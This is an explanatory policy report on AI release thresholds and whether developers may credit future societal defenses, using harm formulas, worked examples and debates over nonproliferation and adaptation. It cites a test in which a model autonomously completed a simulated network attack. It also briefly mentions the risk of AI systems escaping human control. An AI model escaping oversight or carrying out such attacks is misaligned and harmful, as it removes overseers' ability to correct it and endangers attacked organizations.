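# Defender head starts and credit for future hardening in AI release thresholds

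## How release thresholds work and where defenses enter them

A release threshold is the level of dangerous capability above which an AI developer withholds a model or adds protections before releasing it. Dangerous capabilities are those that could help someone do large-scale harm, such as breaking into company networks or building a biological weapon. Developers test new models for these capabilities and release those below the threshold with ordinary precautions. If a model is above the threshold, the developer must add protections, such as blocking certain requests or checking who the users are, or keep the model in-house.

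The harm a capability does also depends on conditions outside the model. A program that finds flaws in old server software is a serious threat while many firms run that software, but a minor one after they update it. Hardening is any change outside the model that makes an attack less likely to succeed or less harmful, such as fixing software or stockpiling vaccines. On release day, some hardening is in place and some is only expected. The question is whether a developer may take credit for future hardening, which means counting the expected part as if it lowered the model's risk now. One proposal for making this practice safer is to give defenders a head start, a period in which they can use a capability that most attackers cannot yet use.

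Anthropic and OpenAI published the first policies built around thresholds in late 2023, and more than a dozen leading firms had followed by June 2025, according to *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, governments and companies set a goal of defining the thresholds at which risks become severe, but *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) notes that nobody has since published a set that everyone accepts.

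### From a threat model to a threshold

A threshold ideally starts from a threat model, which describes who might attack, whom they would attack, what steps they would take, and what obstacles they would face. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out one procedure in detail. It combines types of attacker with types of target and types of attack. This can give 560 combinations for cyberattacks alone, so the procedure drops the implausible ones, such as amateurs attacking well-guarded military systems, and keeps a small set, mostly of kinds that have been common in the past. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method and arrives at nine scenarios. In one, a criminal group attacks a small firm with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until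 the victim pays.

Each scenario then becomes a chain of steps. The ransomware group has to get into the network, move around inside it, reach something valuable, and lock or steal it. Every step has a probability of success given that the earlier steps worked, and the product of these probabilities is the attack's overall chance of success. In a made-up example with four steps at 0.5 each, the attack succeeds about 6 percent of the time. If a model raises two of the steps to 0.8, that becomes 16 percent. A defense that halves the attacker's odds at any single step then lowers it to 8 percent.

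A defense reduces risk less when attackers have another way to complete the same step. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an attacker breaking into a firm's systems, either by phishing (tricking an employee) or by exploiting a software flaw. If the chances of success are 0.3 and 0.2, again only for illustration, the attacker gets in by one route or the other with probability 1 − (0.7 × 0.8), or 0.44. Fixing every software flaw would lower this to 0.3, removing only about a third of the risk at that step. Similarly, screening orders for synthetic DNA closes one way of obtaining a pathogen, but laboratory collections and natural samples remain. Credit for a future defense therefore has to account for what attackers would do instead.

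The last input is the model's own contribution. Data on real attacks with AI are scarce, so Murray and colleagues rely on expert judgment. They ask experts how likely a criminal group would be to complete a given attack step with a model that can solve a particular test problem but nothing harder. They also ask the experts to consider which existing defenses the model would help overcome and which would hold however capable it became. The assumptions about defenses are therefore part of the experts' answers for each step, and they concern defenses that already exist. A developer can then set the threshold at the capability level where the estimated harm passes an acceptable limit.

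### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

That procedure involves a capability threshold, which limits what a model can do before extra protections become necessary, and a risk threshold, which limits how likely and how severe the harm itself can be. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives an example of a risk threshold: the likelihood of cybercriminals using a system to cause some amount of damage must not rise by more than some number of percentage points. Other industries have long used risk thresholds. In US aviation, failures that would prevent a safe landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours.

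Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds are better in principle but capability thresholds are better in practice, because a developer can test what a model does, whereas estimates of the resulting harm are still very unreliable. They recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then deciding mainly by capability. Companies have mostly adopted the second part of this advice. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) lists capability thresholds as the most common type but cautions that they can fail to account for how people use a system after release.

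A capability threshold rests on an assumption, usually unstated, about the world's defenses at the time it was written. The threshold becomes too strict if defenses improve, and too lax if they decay or attackers find ways around them. The case for crediting future hardening starts from the first possibility, which Koessler and colleagues raise. They argue that companies have looked mostly at whether a capability could cause great harm and too little at how likely that is, which can make thresholds overly restrictive, since harm may never materialize if attackers lack access to the model or society is "ramping up its defenses".

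The same paper offers a reason to be wary of giving credit for future defenses. Risk thresholds give companies an incentive to produce low risk estimates, and assuming that defenses will improve is a convenient way to get one, because no test before release can refute the assumption. Developers are also not especially well placed to forecast those defenses. As Koessler and colleagues point out, companies know what their models can do, while governments hold much of the intelligence on society's weak points and on who might exploit them.

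Many company policies have two stages. Crossing a capability threshold triggers a closer look, and the developer then decides whether the model, with its protections, is safe enough to deploy. Developers explicitly consider defenses at the second stage. According to the Frontier Model Forum, they weigh capability tests, the expected effectiveness of safeguards, and "societal resilience", which could mean resilience today or resilience next year. OpenAI's policy seems to mean present defenses in at least one passage, on novel biological threats, which refers to "few available societal safeguards" (quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025).

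Even a raw test score depends on an assumption about defenses. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic introduced in April 2026, on simulated company networks. According to figures that Anterola and colleagues collected, the model completed a 32-step network attack in 6 of 10 attempts, while models from that February had completed it in none. But the simulated networks had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself once someone had given it a way in. Anterola and colleagues nonetheless propose setting a minimum threshold at this level, so that any completion rate clearly above zero would trigger stronger safeguards. A developer that adopted this threshold would be assuming almost no defense, while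 one that waited until a model could beat a well-defended network would in effect be giving defenders a good deal of credit.

### The harm formula

For any one type of attack, Anterola and colleagues calculate expected yearly harm as a product:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

They add this up across types of attack and compare the total with the harm that would occur without AI. They also scale it by a factor that depends on the form of release. The factor is 1 when the public can use the model through the developer's own online service, lower when the developer restricts access, and can be higher than 1 for an open-weight release, in which the developer publishes the model's parameters for anyone to download and modify.

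A single yearly figure hides any change in defenses during the year. To see where future hardening comes in, write the sum month by month:

H = Σₜ Nₜ × P(M, Dₜ) × hₜ

Nₜ is the number of attempts in month t, and hₜ is the harm per success. P is the chance of success, which depends on the model M and on the defenses Dₜ in place that month. Defenses can also affect the other terms. Backups and vaccines, for example, mostly lower hₜ. The dispute over credit is about which defenses Dₜ to assume for future months.

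People often run together three things that belong in different parts of this formula:

- **Safeguards** are protections in or around the model itself, such as refusals, misuse filters and account checks. They reduce how many attackers get useful help from it. The developer controls them and can test them before release.
- **Existing defenses** are the D of release day: spam filters, vaccine stocks, and the patches that people have already installed. (A patch is a software update that removes a vulnerability, and it protects only those who install it.) The developer does not control these, but somebody can go and measure them.
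- **Expected defenses** are the D of later months. Nobody can measure them yet, and the developer usually depends on other people to deliver them.

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) separate existing defenses from future ones better than most. Their method for assessing misuse of openly released models has six steps. The third is to describe existing defenses. The fifth is to assess how easily society could defend against the new risk, including how defenses will evolve. They applied the method to two cases. For tools that search software for vulnerabilities, they judged the added risk of open models low and thought defenders could use the same models to protect themselves. For fake sexual images of real people, they found considerable added risk and no good defense, partly because the image models run on an ordinary phone.

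The first judgment, made in February 2024, explicitly assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that the balance between attack and defense would not shift dramatically as models improved. Two years later, models were completing network attacks from start to finish in AISI's tests. This does not show that the assumption about defenders has failed, but it means that a 2024 verdict of low risk needs a new forecast to support it.

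Published harm estimates for cyberattacks, by contrast, tend to leave out new defenses. Murray and colleagues omit them from their nine scenarios because attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders. That is a good reason to expect defenders to lag, but a poor reason to assume new defenses will have no effect, since defenders will still adopt AI, only more slowly. They do say that future work should include new defenses.

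Anterola and colleagues also start by assuming no defensive credit, then test how much that assumption matters. Their central estimate is that a model at the level of Mythos Preview, if open to the public, would add $67.9 billion of harm a year. About 73 percent of that comes from common, low-skill attacks such as phishing. If defensive AI cancelled a quarter of the low-skill harm, the total would fall to $55.5 billion, and if it cancelled three quarters, to $30.7 billion. Even if it cancelled all of it, more than $18 billion would remain. Their reference point for unacceptable harm is $1 billion, so credit for defenses against low-skill attacks doesn't change the answer for public release. It might matter more for a restricted release. With no defensive credit, a developer would have to cut effective exposure to about 1.5 percent of what public access gives to get under $1 billion. By the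 same arithmetic, if defensive AI cancelled three quarters of the low-skill harm, the developer could allow a little over 3 percent.

These dollar figures deserve little weight because Anterola and colleagues chose most of the inputs themselves, including the split between low-skill and high-skill attacks, and describe the results as illustrative. The exercise still shows that a large defensive improvement can leave a release decision unchanged. Credit for defenses changes the decision only when the estimate is already close to the limit, or when the defense works against the attacks that matter most.

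### Full credit, no credit and credit on delivery

In an example with invented numbers, a released model causes 1 unit of harm a month for 24 months without a new defense. Somebody has promised a defense for month 6, and if it arrives on time, harm falls to 0.2 units a month for the remaining 18 months.

Giving credit for future hardening means assigning a probability, p, to the promised defense arriving. A developer that gives full credit sets p at 1 and expects 6 units of harm before the defense arrives and 18 × 0.2 = 3.6 after, or 9.6 in total. If it gives no credit, it holds defenses fixed at their release-day level and expects 24. In general, expected harm is 24 − 14.4p, which is 16.8 if the defense has even odds of arriving. If the developer's limit were 15 units, the release would pass only when p was at least 0.625.

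A developer can also give credit only for defenses that others have already delivered. On release day this has the same effect as giving no credit, because the promised defense does not exist yet. The two approaches differ later, when the developer estimates the harm still to come, for instance when deciding whether to widen access.

| Rule | Release day: harm over 24 months | Month 6, defense has arrived: harm over the next 18 months | Month 6, defense has not arrived |
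| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full credit | 9.6 | 3.6 | 18, or less if the developer accepts a new promised date |
| Even odds | 16.8 | 3.6 | 18 if the developer now gives up on the defense |
| Credit on delivery | 24 | 3.6 | 18 |
| No credit | 24 | 18 | 18 |

Full credit can go badly wrong in the top right cell. Suppose that at month 6 the defense is late and its makers now promise it for month 12. A developer that believes them puts the remaining harm at 8.4 units. If the same thing happens at month 12, the developer can make the same estimate again, and its estimates never show how badly the release is going. In the bottom row, the developer makes the opposite error and keeps counting a danger that has mostly gone.

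The length of the period matters too, because a short one makes future defenses look less valuable and leaves out slow attacks. Murray and colleagues estimate harm over one year. Koessler and colleagues suggest that 12 months might suit companies' planning, though they note that developing a biological weapon may take several years. In the example, the promised defense cuts harm by 40 percent over 12 months, from 12 units to 7.2, and by 60 percent over 24 months.

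The example leaves out a lot, including the spread of possible outcomes. The expected harm of 16.8 units is the average of two equally likely outcomes, 9.6 and 24 units. If the limit were 20 units, the release would pass on expected harm but still have an even chance of exceeding the limit. Murray and colleagues raise a similar concern about their own models, which estimate average harm and may miss rare disasters.

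Harm is also unlikely to continue at a steady rate and then drop in a single month. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models software vulnerabilities as a queue. New ones keep arriving, defenders have limited time to deal with them, and each may attract more attackers the longer it stays unpatched. The model treats discovery and patching as separate bottlenecks, so AI that finds flaws faster does not help enough unless defenders can also fix them faster.

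The example leaves out benefits, as does the method of Kapoor and colleagues, who say it is not a complete guide to release decisions because it does not weigh benefits or the downsides of not releasing. One omitted benefit is especially important because it can affect p. Defenders may need the model to build the promised defense, in which case p depends on whether the developer releases the model, and to whom.

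If a competitor would release an equally capable model at month 3, and attackers would do the same harm with it, the first release adds only 3 units of harm. Koessler and colleagues warn that this reasoning could lead each company to behave recklessly, partly because it expects the others to. The Frontier Model Forum adds that many small increases in risk, each acceptable alone, can compound into a large one. The example also leaves out whether the developer can withdraw the model if the defense never comes.

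People hold roughly four positions on how defenses should affect release decisions. One is that a developer should count only defenses that already exist and work, because promised defenses don't protect anyone yet. Another is that society's adaptation should count, since a threshold that ignores it will hold back useful models over dangers that are shrinking. A third is that defenders should get the model first, so they have a head start to fix what they can before attackers have anything comparable. The fourth is that wide access strengthens defense faster, because most people who need to defend themselves will never be on a short list of trusted users.

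## The view that only existing defenses should count

People who hold this view would judge a model against the defenses in place on release day. In the monthly formula, they would set every future Dₜ equal to today's D, even if defenses were likely to improve. Hardly anyone has defended this in print as a rule for thresholds. The case for it draws mostly on work about related questions, such as who should have access to dangerous technology and whether AI helps attackers more than defenders.

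### The case against credit

The simplest objection to credit is that the developer making the forecast usually wants to release. In the earlier example, a release passed if the promised defense had at least a 62.5 percent chance of arriving on time. A developer that privately put the chance at 50 percent would need only a little optimism to reach that threshold.

*Tipping the Scales* (Withers, 2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes the pressure developers are under. Leading US developers assess the risks of their own models, and several have rushed that work or published it late. METR, an outside evaluator, had six days to test OpenAI's o1-preview, and xAI released Grok 4 more than a month before its safety documents. Withers accepts that such decisions can be reasonable when early signs are reassuring. But if commercial pressure can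 rush a test of a developer's own model, it can more easily bias a guess about other people's defenses. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) makes the broader complaint that developers have set society's tolerance for AI risk themselves because legislatures and the public never agreed on one.

This is a good reason to discount developers' forecasts, or to get forecasts from someone else, but it doesn't show that the discount should be 100 percent. A government agency with nothing to gain from release might put p at 0.4 rather than 0.

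The party promising a defense is also rarely the one that has to build it. An AI developer can predict that hospitals will update their software, but the hospitals have to do it. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) explains that how likely they are to follow through depends partly on the kind of fix. The owner of a website can protect every visitor by changing its code once. But when a researcher showed in 2003 how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, the only complete remedy was for each building to stop using master keys.

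Even easy fixes can go undone for years. In 2007 the nonprofit MITRE listed 13 "unforgivable" kinds of software flaw, all well known and easy to detect. Withers reports that most of them still appear on MITRE's list of stubborn weaknesses. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) discusses a finding by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe that rising investment on both sides tends to help attackers at first and defenders later. That later benefit, however, depends on companies spending money on defense.

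Harm can begin on the day a model is released, while protection takes longer. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan oppose heavy restrictions on AI companies but concede part of this point, that an attacker can do damage without going through the slow process by which organizations adopt new tools. Even a patch can help attackers at first, because they can study it to find the flaw it repairs and then attack anyone who has not installed it. This has typically taken them days or weeks, according to Withers, and the interval has been shrinking. Defenders could install every patch automatically, but a faulty update can then do great damage, as one from the security firm CrowdStrike did in July 2024.

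The timing argument is weaker than it looks, because even an assessment that gives full credit for a future defense includes the harm done before that defense arrives. Timing becomes decisive when a single early attack could do most of the damage, for example by starting an epidemic in month 2 when the vaccine arrives in month 6.

The incentive argument is that giving credit for unfinished defenses can make them less likely to be finished. If only finished defenses count, a developer that wants to release has a reason to help finish them, for instance by paying for patches. If promises count, it can release first and has less reason to follow up. Suppose a developer estimates p at 0.7 from the current effort behind a defense, which gives an expected harm of 13.9 units against a limit of 15. It releases the model, the pressure to finish the defense eases, and p falls to 0.5. Expected harm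 is now 16.8 units, so the release should not have passed.

Something like this may have happened in climate policy. McLaren and Markusson's *The co-evolution of technological promises, modelling, policies and climate change targets* traces international climate targets through five phases since 1992. In each phase, policymakers counted on technologies that later arrived on a small scale or hardly at all. Carbon capture, for example, was supposed to cut emissions from fossil-fuel power plants by up to 90 percent. It got little further than research facilities in the years that followed, yet power companies could build new fossil-fuel plants on the grounds that the plants were ready to have carbon capture added. McLaren and Markusson think even sincere promises caused delay, because they made costly steps that people already understood seem less urgent.

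Their evidence is a historical narrative with examples mainly from the UK, so it cannot show how much governments would have done without the promises. The effect could also be the opposite for AI, since visible attacks after a release may push people to build defenses. Shevlane and Dafoe list sounding the alarm as a possible benefit of disclosure, though they note that it adds little when defenders already know about the danger. Still, the incentive argument is probably the best one for giving no credit at all, because it applies even when the forecaster is honest and well informed. Some promised countermeasures for AI have also fallen short, including deepfake detection and text watermarking.

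### The nonproliferation argument

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that governments should keep the most dangerous AI capabilities away from terrorists and small hostile states, much as they already do with nuclear material. They think technologies that favor defenders should spread widely, while those that favor attackers should not spread if they could cause a catastrophe. If a technology favors attackers but can do only local harm, they consider its spread debatable.

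They put AI that can help engineer pathogens or attack critical infrastructure in the last category. Cures take a long time to develop, many viruses still have none, and a pathogen multiplies while researchers work. An attacker needs only one flaw that the defenders missed, and power and water systems often run for years even with known flaws because operators cannot shut them down for an update, the software's maker has gone out of business, or other equipment needs the old version.

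Their plan for nonproliferation has three pillars:

- Compute security means knowing where advanced AI chips are and keeping them from smugglers. Governments would license sales and inspect data centers, and chips could report their location or shut down in the wrong country.
- Information security means protecting a model's parameters from theft and leaks. The aim is to stop well-funded terrorist groups and rogue employees, since keeping out a superpower seems implausible to them. They also suggest an international ban on publishing the parameters of models that match expert virologists.
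- AI security, their name for the remaining pillar, mostly means safeguards, along with government testing and legal liability for developers.

None of this directly addresses credit for future hardening. Hendrycks and colleagues do not propose freezing thresholds at today's defenses, and they would let vetted virologists and companies use capabilities withheld from the public. They also say that nonproliferation isn't permanent and that its purpose is to give policymakers time to build more durable defenses.

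They do forecast that defenses in biology and critical infrastructure will lag behind attacks. A developer that accepted this forecast would set p low in those fields, but could still give a good deal of credit for the Chrome web browser, which they describe as more resilient because it gets frequent updates. So the nonproliferation argument supports giving little credit in particular fields, but a rule of no credit anywhere needs other support, such as the incentive argument.

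### Whether AI will favor attackers

The CNAS report is more tentative than its place in this debate might suggest. Withers thinks AI has helped defenders on balance so far, because it lets them monitor large networks and respond at machine speed. He thinks it will tend to keep favoring them on the margin, but describes three developments that could reverse this. He gives these developments more space because the consequences would be serious, but says the evidence for them is not necessarily stronger.

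The cost of running the best models can put defenders at a disadvantage. Older automated tools cost little to run, so a defender could use them everywhere. The newest models often do better the longer they run, but longer runs cost more. In a hypothetical case where a thorough search for flaws costs $2,000 per system, a firm with 500 systems would pay $1 million to check them all, while an attacker could check ten for $20,000 and would need only one flaw. The price of any given level of ability has fallen at least tenfold a year since 2020, but the problem remains if attackers can buy the latest models at the higher launch price. The example overstates the problem where many firms run the same software, because its maker can search once for all of them.

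Withers's second concern is that AI could automate whole attacks. Sophisticated operations have taken months to prepare, which helps explain why cyberattacks played only a modest part in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. If AI can prepare attacks much faster, states could use them to support a military strike, and the conflict might escalate before diplomats could respond. In September 2025, Withers called a fully autonomous hacker speculative. That judgment is out of date, since Mythos Preview was completing simulated network attacks from start to finish by April 2026.

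He also worries that unreliable AI hurts defenders more than attackers. An attacker whose tool fails nine times in ten can keep trying, but a hospital cannot accept a security system that occasionally locks out its own doctors.

Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, think attacks are often easier because they take less coordination than a comprehensive defense, but they find the overall balance between offense and defense unclear and expect it to vary by field. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity. A better model may not help defenders much there. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example of a very capable protein model that still cannot easily find a cure for a toxin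 designed with a weaker model.

Knowing for certain whether attackers or defenders have the advantage would not settle whether future defenses should count. Attackers can have the advantage in a field where defenses are improving quickly, and a release decision depends on how much harm will remain after they improve. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) questions whether it is even useful to ask which side is ahead, since the goal is to push the balance toward defense either way. Withers draws no conclusion about how to set thresholds. He warns that overly strict regulation could block defensive uses whose benefits outweigh their risks, and suggests that developers could sometimes give powerful tools to defenders first.

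### When defenses improve and the threshold doesn't

A developer that holds D at its level on the day it writes a threshold may keep blocking models long after the danger has passed, as in the no-credit row of the earlier table. The public would lose any benefits those models could bring to medicine or research and gain very little safety.

Supporters of this view can reply that "existing" should mean existing at the time of each decision, so that a defense counts once it is in place. This answers most of the objection, but it requires the developer to review its thresholds regularly and someone to keep measuring the defenses.

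This view is harder to defend when a defense is nearly certain but has not arrived. Suppose a software maker has finished a patch that will install itself on almost every computer within two weeks. Giving the patch no credit seems absurd, but supporters of the view can reply that the AI developer could wait two weeks. A short wait does little harm, and forecasts of more distant defenses are probably unreliable. This reply works for most software, but less well for a defense that is slow and fairly predictable, such as a vaccine stockpile that a government has already paid for and a factory will take three years to fill. Refusing all credit in that case would mean a long delay, which the uncertainty might not justify.

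Counting only existing defenses can also produce a deadlock. If defenders need the model to build a defense, and the developer will not release the model until that defense exists, neither the defense nor the release will happen. To avoid this, supporters of this view have to allow defenders some access before release, which brings their position close to that of people who favor a head start for defenders.

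### When rivals don't hold back

One developer's restraint does not stop others from reaching the same capability. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2, a model that wrote plausible text, because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Two master's students at Brown University then built and published their own version, partly to show that holding it back was futile. Kapoor and Narayanan think the same problem applies to AI in general, because the core techniques are well known and rivals can match the best models within months.

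Shevlane and Dafoe reply that researchers should ask what decision they would want everyone in the field to make, and ignore the possibility that someone else will publish soon.

Companies have mostly not taken this advice. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six of the thirteen organizations with published safety frameworks (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. A company might therefore weaken its own protections if a competitor released a similar model with weaker ones. OpenAI promised that if it did so, it would disclose the change and stay more protective than the other developer.

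Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can apply this reasoning safely. A company may overestimate the risk of a rival's model or miss some of its safeguards, and some risks grow with the number of people using weakly protected models. They compare the reasoning to an airline asking a regulator for looser safety rules because another airline has had more deaths. Standards could collapse suddenly after one company abandons them, or slip a little with each release. If every new model is allowed to add 5 percent to the risk left by the last one, fifteen releases could more than double the risk. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* raises a similar concern about baselines that include the riskiest models already available. A fixed reference point, such as the technology of 2023, would show the total increase.

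Hendrycks and colleagues can answer differently because their plan targets terrorists and rogue states. A rival company or a major power can reach the same capability without making it available to everyone, so the plan can still work if competitors catch up, as long as they control access too. Getting all of them to do so is difficult. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that effective enforcement would mean restricting open-weight models and even access to capable models through developers' own services, and that one breakthrough that makes training cheaper could still defeat it.

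These replies support an industry-wide rule better than they support restraint by a single developer. If a competitor is three months behind, as in the earlier example, one developer's restraint prevents at most three months of harm. That may still be worth doing, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that a delay can give defenders time to prepare. But they think a few months is about the longest delay nonproliferation can achieve, and they would rather governments work on strengthening defenses than on tightening controls.

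## The view that society's adaptation should count

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that restrictions gain a few months at most. If they are right, lasting protection has to come from changes outside the model, and it seems odd to ignore those changes when deciding what is safe to release. People who think society's adaptation should count start from this argument, though they have written mostly about government policy and very little about thresholds.

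### Why restrictions weaken over time

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, agrees in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that AI could make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or release a new bioweapon, that some people would try, and that society cannot currently stop them reliably. She rejects only the conclusion that the world must therefore keep models with these capabilities out of most people's hands indefinitely.

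Her reason is that matching any given level of performance keeps getting cheaper, even though training the best model keeps getting more expensive. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of GPT-3, which cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million in computing to train in 2020. Two years later the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organizations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3.

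Toner therefore separates two kinds of policy target. A frontier target concerns the most advanced systems at any moment, which only a few organizations can afford to train. A fixed-capability target concerns one level of ability, such as being able to help a novice hack the US power grid, and a growing number of people can reach that level. Misuse thresholds are fixed-capability targets, because a model that can help a novice attack the grid is just as dangerous after better models come out.

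She compares the problem to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium. Inspectors could start with the enrichment plants, but they would end up watching anyone who owned a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She thinks an AI task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop with a good gaming chip only a couple of years later. Kapoor and Narayanan's estimate of a few months is shorter partly because it covers any publicly available model, including ones too big for a laptop, which an attacker could run on a rented server without waiting for a laptop version.

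These points count against permanent restriction but have little bearing on a one-year delay, which Toner supports. She reads Hendrycks and colleagues as wanting to restrict access indefinitely, but they too present nonproliferation as temporary. The two sides are closer than her title suggests, and differ mainly over how much effort and intrusion the delay is worth.

### The adaptation buffer

Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when a capability appears in frontier models and when it becomes widely available. During this time, people know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. Much of this preparation doesn't have to involve AI. Her examples for cybersecurity include teaching the operators of power and water systems what to expect, building the best models into widely used defensive software, and planning how the economy would recover from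 a major attack. She also lists biological defenses, many of which take longer to build. She is not an expert in either field and offers these examples to illustrate the scale of effort she has in mind.

The buffer can be widened in two ways. Developers and governments can delay the date when a capability becomes widely available, for instance by keeping the newest models private for a while. Researchers can also forecast the capability earlier, so that defenders start preparing before any model has it. If a good forecast gives 6 months' warning of a capability, and the capability spreads 12 months after it first appears, defenders have 18 months to prepare. Another 6 months of warning would help them as much as another 6 months of delay, without keeping a useful model from anyone.

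Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had reported that its models were on the cusp of doing so. A forecast has to be specific to help society adapt. For example, a hospital cannot decide which of its systems to replace first if it knows only that models will get better at hacking.

She concedes that the buffer may be too short. Someone could find a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, with almost no warning, or the operators of critical infrastructure could be very hard to reform. She would be pessimistic about society's chances if several new threats arrived within a few years, along with economic and geopolitical turmoil. She claims only that making the most of the buffer is a better plan than trying to restrict access forever.

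She also excludes the risk that AI systems escape human control. New technologies have long given bad actors more powerful tools, and societies have usually adapted over time. But societies have no experience with machines more capable than people, so she is less hopeful that they would adapt to this risk. A developer could not use her argument to relax a threshold for loss of control.

### Avoidance, defense and remedy

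Bernardi and colleagues, who give a more systematic account of adaptation, define it as reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability at a given level of diffusion. Safeguards and restricted access do not count as adaptation, because they change what models can do or who has them.

They trace harm through five stages. Someone develops a capability, it spreads, somebody uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm leads to wider damage. Society can adapt at each of the last three stages:

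- **Avoidance** makes dangerous use harder or less attractive, for example through the threat of prosecution.
- **Defense** makes it less likely that dangerous use causes the initial harm.
- **Remedy** limits the damage that follows.

In one case that Bernardi and colleagues work through, a terrorist group uses AI to attack critical infrastructure. Such groups may be more willing than states to do this because they fear retaliation less. Avoidance could include international agreements to track and prosecute attackers, and better detection of intruders before they act. Defense could include using AI to find and patch vulnerabilities, and networks through which organizations warn each other of attacks. Remedy could include backup power for hospitals, compensation for victims, and drills for restarting the power grid. Bernardi and colleagues do not claim that these particular measures would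 work well, and they do not estimate how much any of them would reduce harm.

Their categories fit the monthly harm formula fairly neatly. Avoidance mostly lowers the number of attempts, Nₜ, defense lowers the chance of success, P, and remedy lowers the harm per success, hₜ. Because the formula multiplies these terms, modest reductions in each can combine into a large one. If each fell by 30 percent, expected harm would fall by about 66 percent.

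Adaptation also has to continue after the first response. Bernardi and colleagues describe a cycle in which people identify a risk, choose a response, implement it and measure whether it works. They call a society's capacity to keep doing this its resilience. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, an essay by one of the paper's coauthors, uses road safety as a precedent. Road deaths began to fall around 1970, even as the number of vehicles grew, thanks to seatbelts, crumple zones, speed limits and changing attitudes to drunk driving. This suggests that societies do adapt, but that it can take a long time, since cars had been common for decades by then.

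### One chokepoint or many defenses

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the main defenses against misuse have to be outside the model because a model usually lacks the information to determine what its output is for. A request for a persuasive email looks the same whether it comes from a marketing department or a criminal. Email filters, browser protections and staff training can stop a phishing attack without anyone having to know the sender's intentions when the email is written.

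They also consider nonproliferation brittle. It depends on keeping capable models in a few hands, so a single leak of a model's parameters can defeat it, as can cheaper training. Concentration also means that a flaw in one model can expose every product built on it, much as computer worms in the 2000s spread through the many machines running Microsoft Windows. Resilience spreads protection across many organizations, so if one measure fails, others remain.

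If three independent measures each cut harm by 30 percent, together they cut it by 66 percent, and if one fails, the other two still cut it by 51 percent, whereas a single restriction that cut harm by 66 percent would give no protection after it failed. But the measures may not be independent. A hospital with no money for security will probably be late with its patches, its training and its backups, so all three could fail together and leave it with much less protection than calculated.

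History also gives some support to both sides. In a later Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that the internet brought new kinds of attack, and that society responded with better browsers, automated testing, faster patching and payments to people who reported flaws, without needing to restrict access to computers. They admit that the transition was painful, with 15-year-olds able to bring down leading shopping sites, and that government help might have reduced the damage. A developer that had counted on these defenses would have been right about the eventual outcome but wrong about the transition, which is the period a release decision mostly concerns.

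That November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated the case in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* when they announced a new research nonprofit, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. They call resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks and want it to become a central one, alongside others such as alignment, the effort to make models behave as people intend.

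Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan also hold that the speed of human and organizational change, more than progress in capabilities, will limit how fast AI transforms society. This makes credit for future hardening harder to justify, because hardening is largely organizational change. If organizations are as slow as these writers think, defenses will tend to arrive late, and a developer should lower p or assume a later date.

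### What a moving threshold would look like

Toner approves of the current practice of keeping the newest models private, with openly available equivalents following months or years later. Bernardi and colleagues recommend staged release, in which a developer widens access gradually. Both approaches give society more time to prepare before access is wide. None of these writers proposes a rule that would let developers release models on the basis of defenses that are expected but not yet in place.

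Still, their arguments seem to imply that thresholds should move as defenses improve. Narayanan and Kapoor come close to saying this when they ask policymakers to measure the balance between attack and defense in each field, rather than offensive capability alone.

For models that anyone can download, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework (2026)* explicitly compares the exposure a release creates with the amount of harm society can absorb. Exposure depends on the model's capabilities, the likely attackers and the setting. The same model can therefore be above the threshold in one society and below it in another. But the framework refers to resilience at the time of release, so it supports updating thresholds as defenses arrive, not giving credit for defenses that are only expected.

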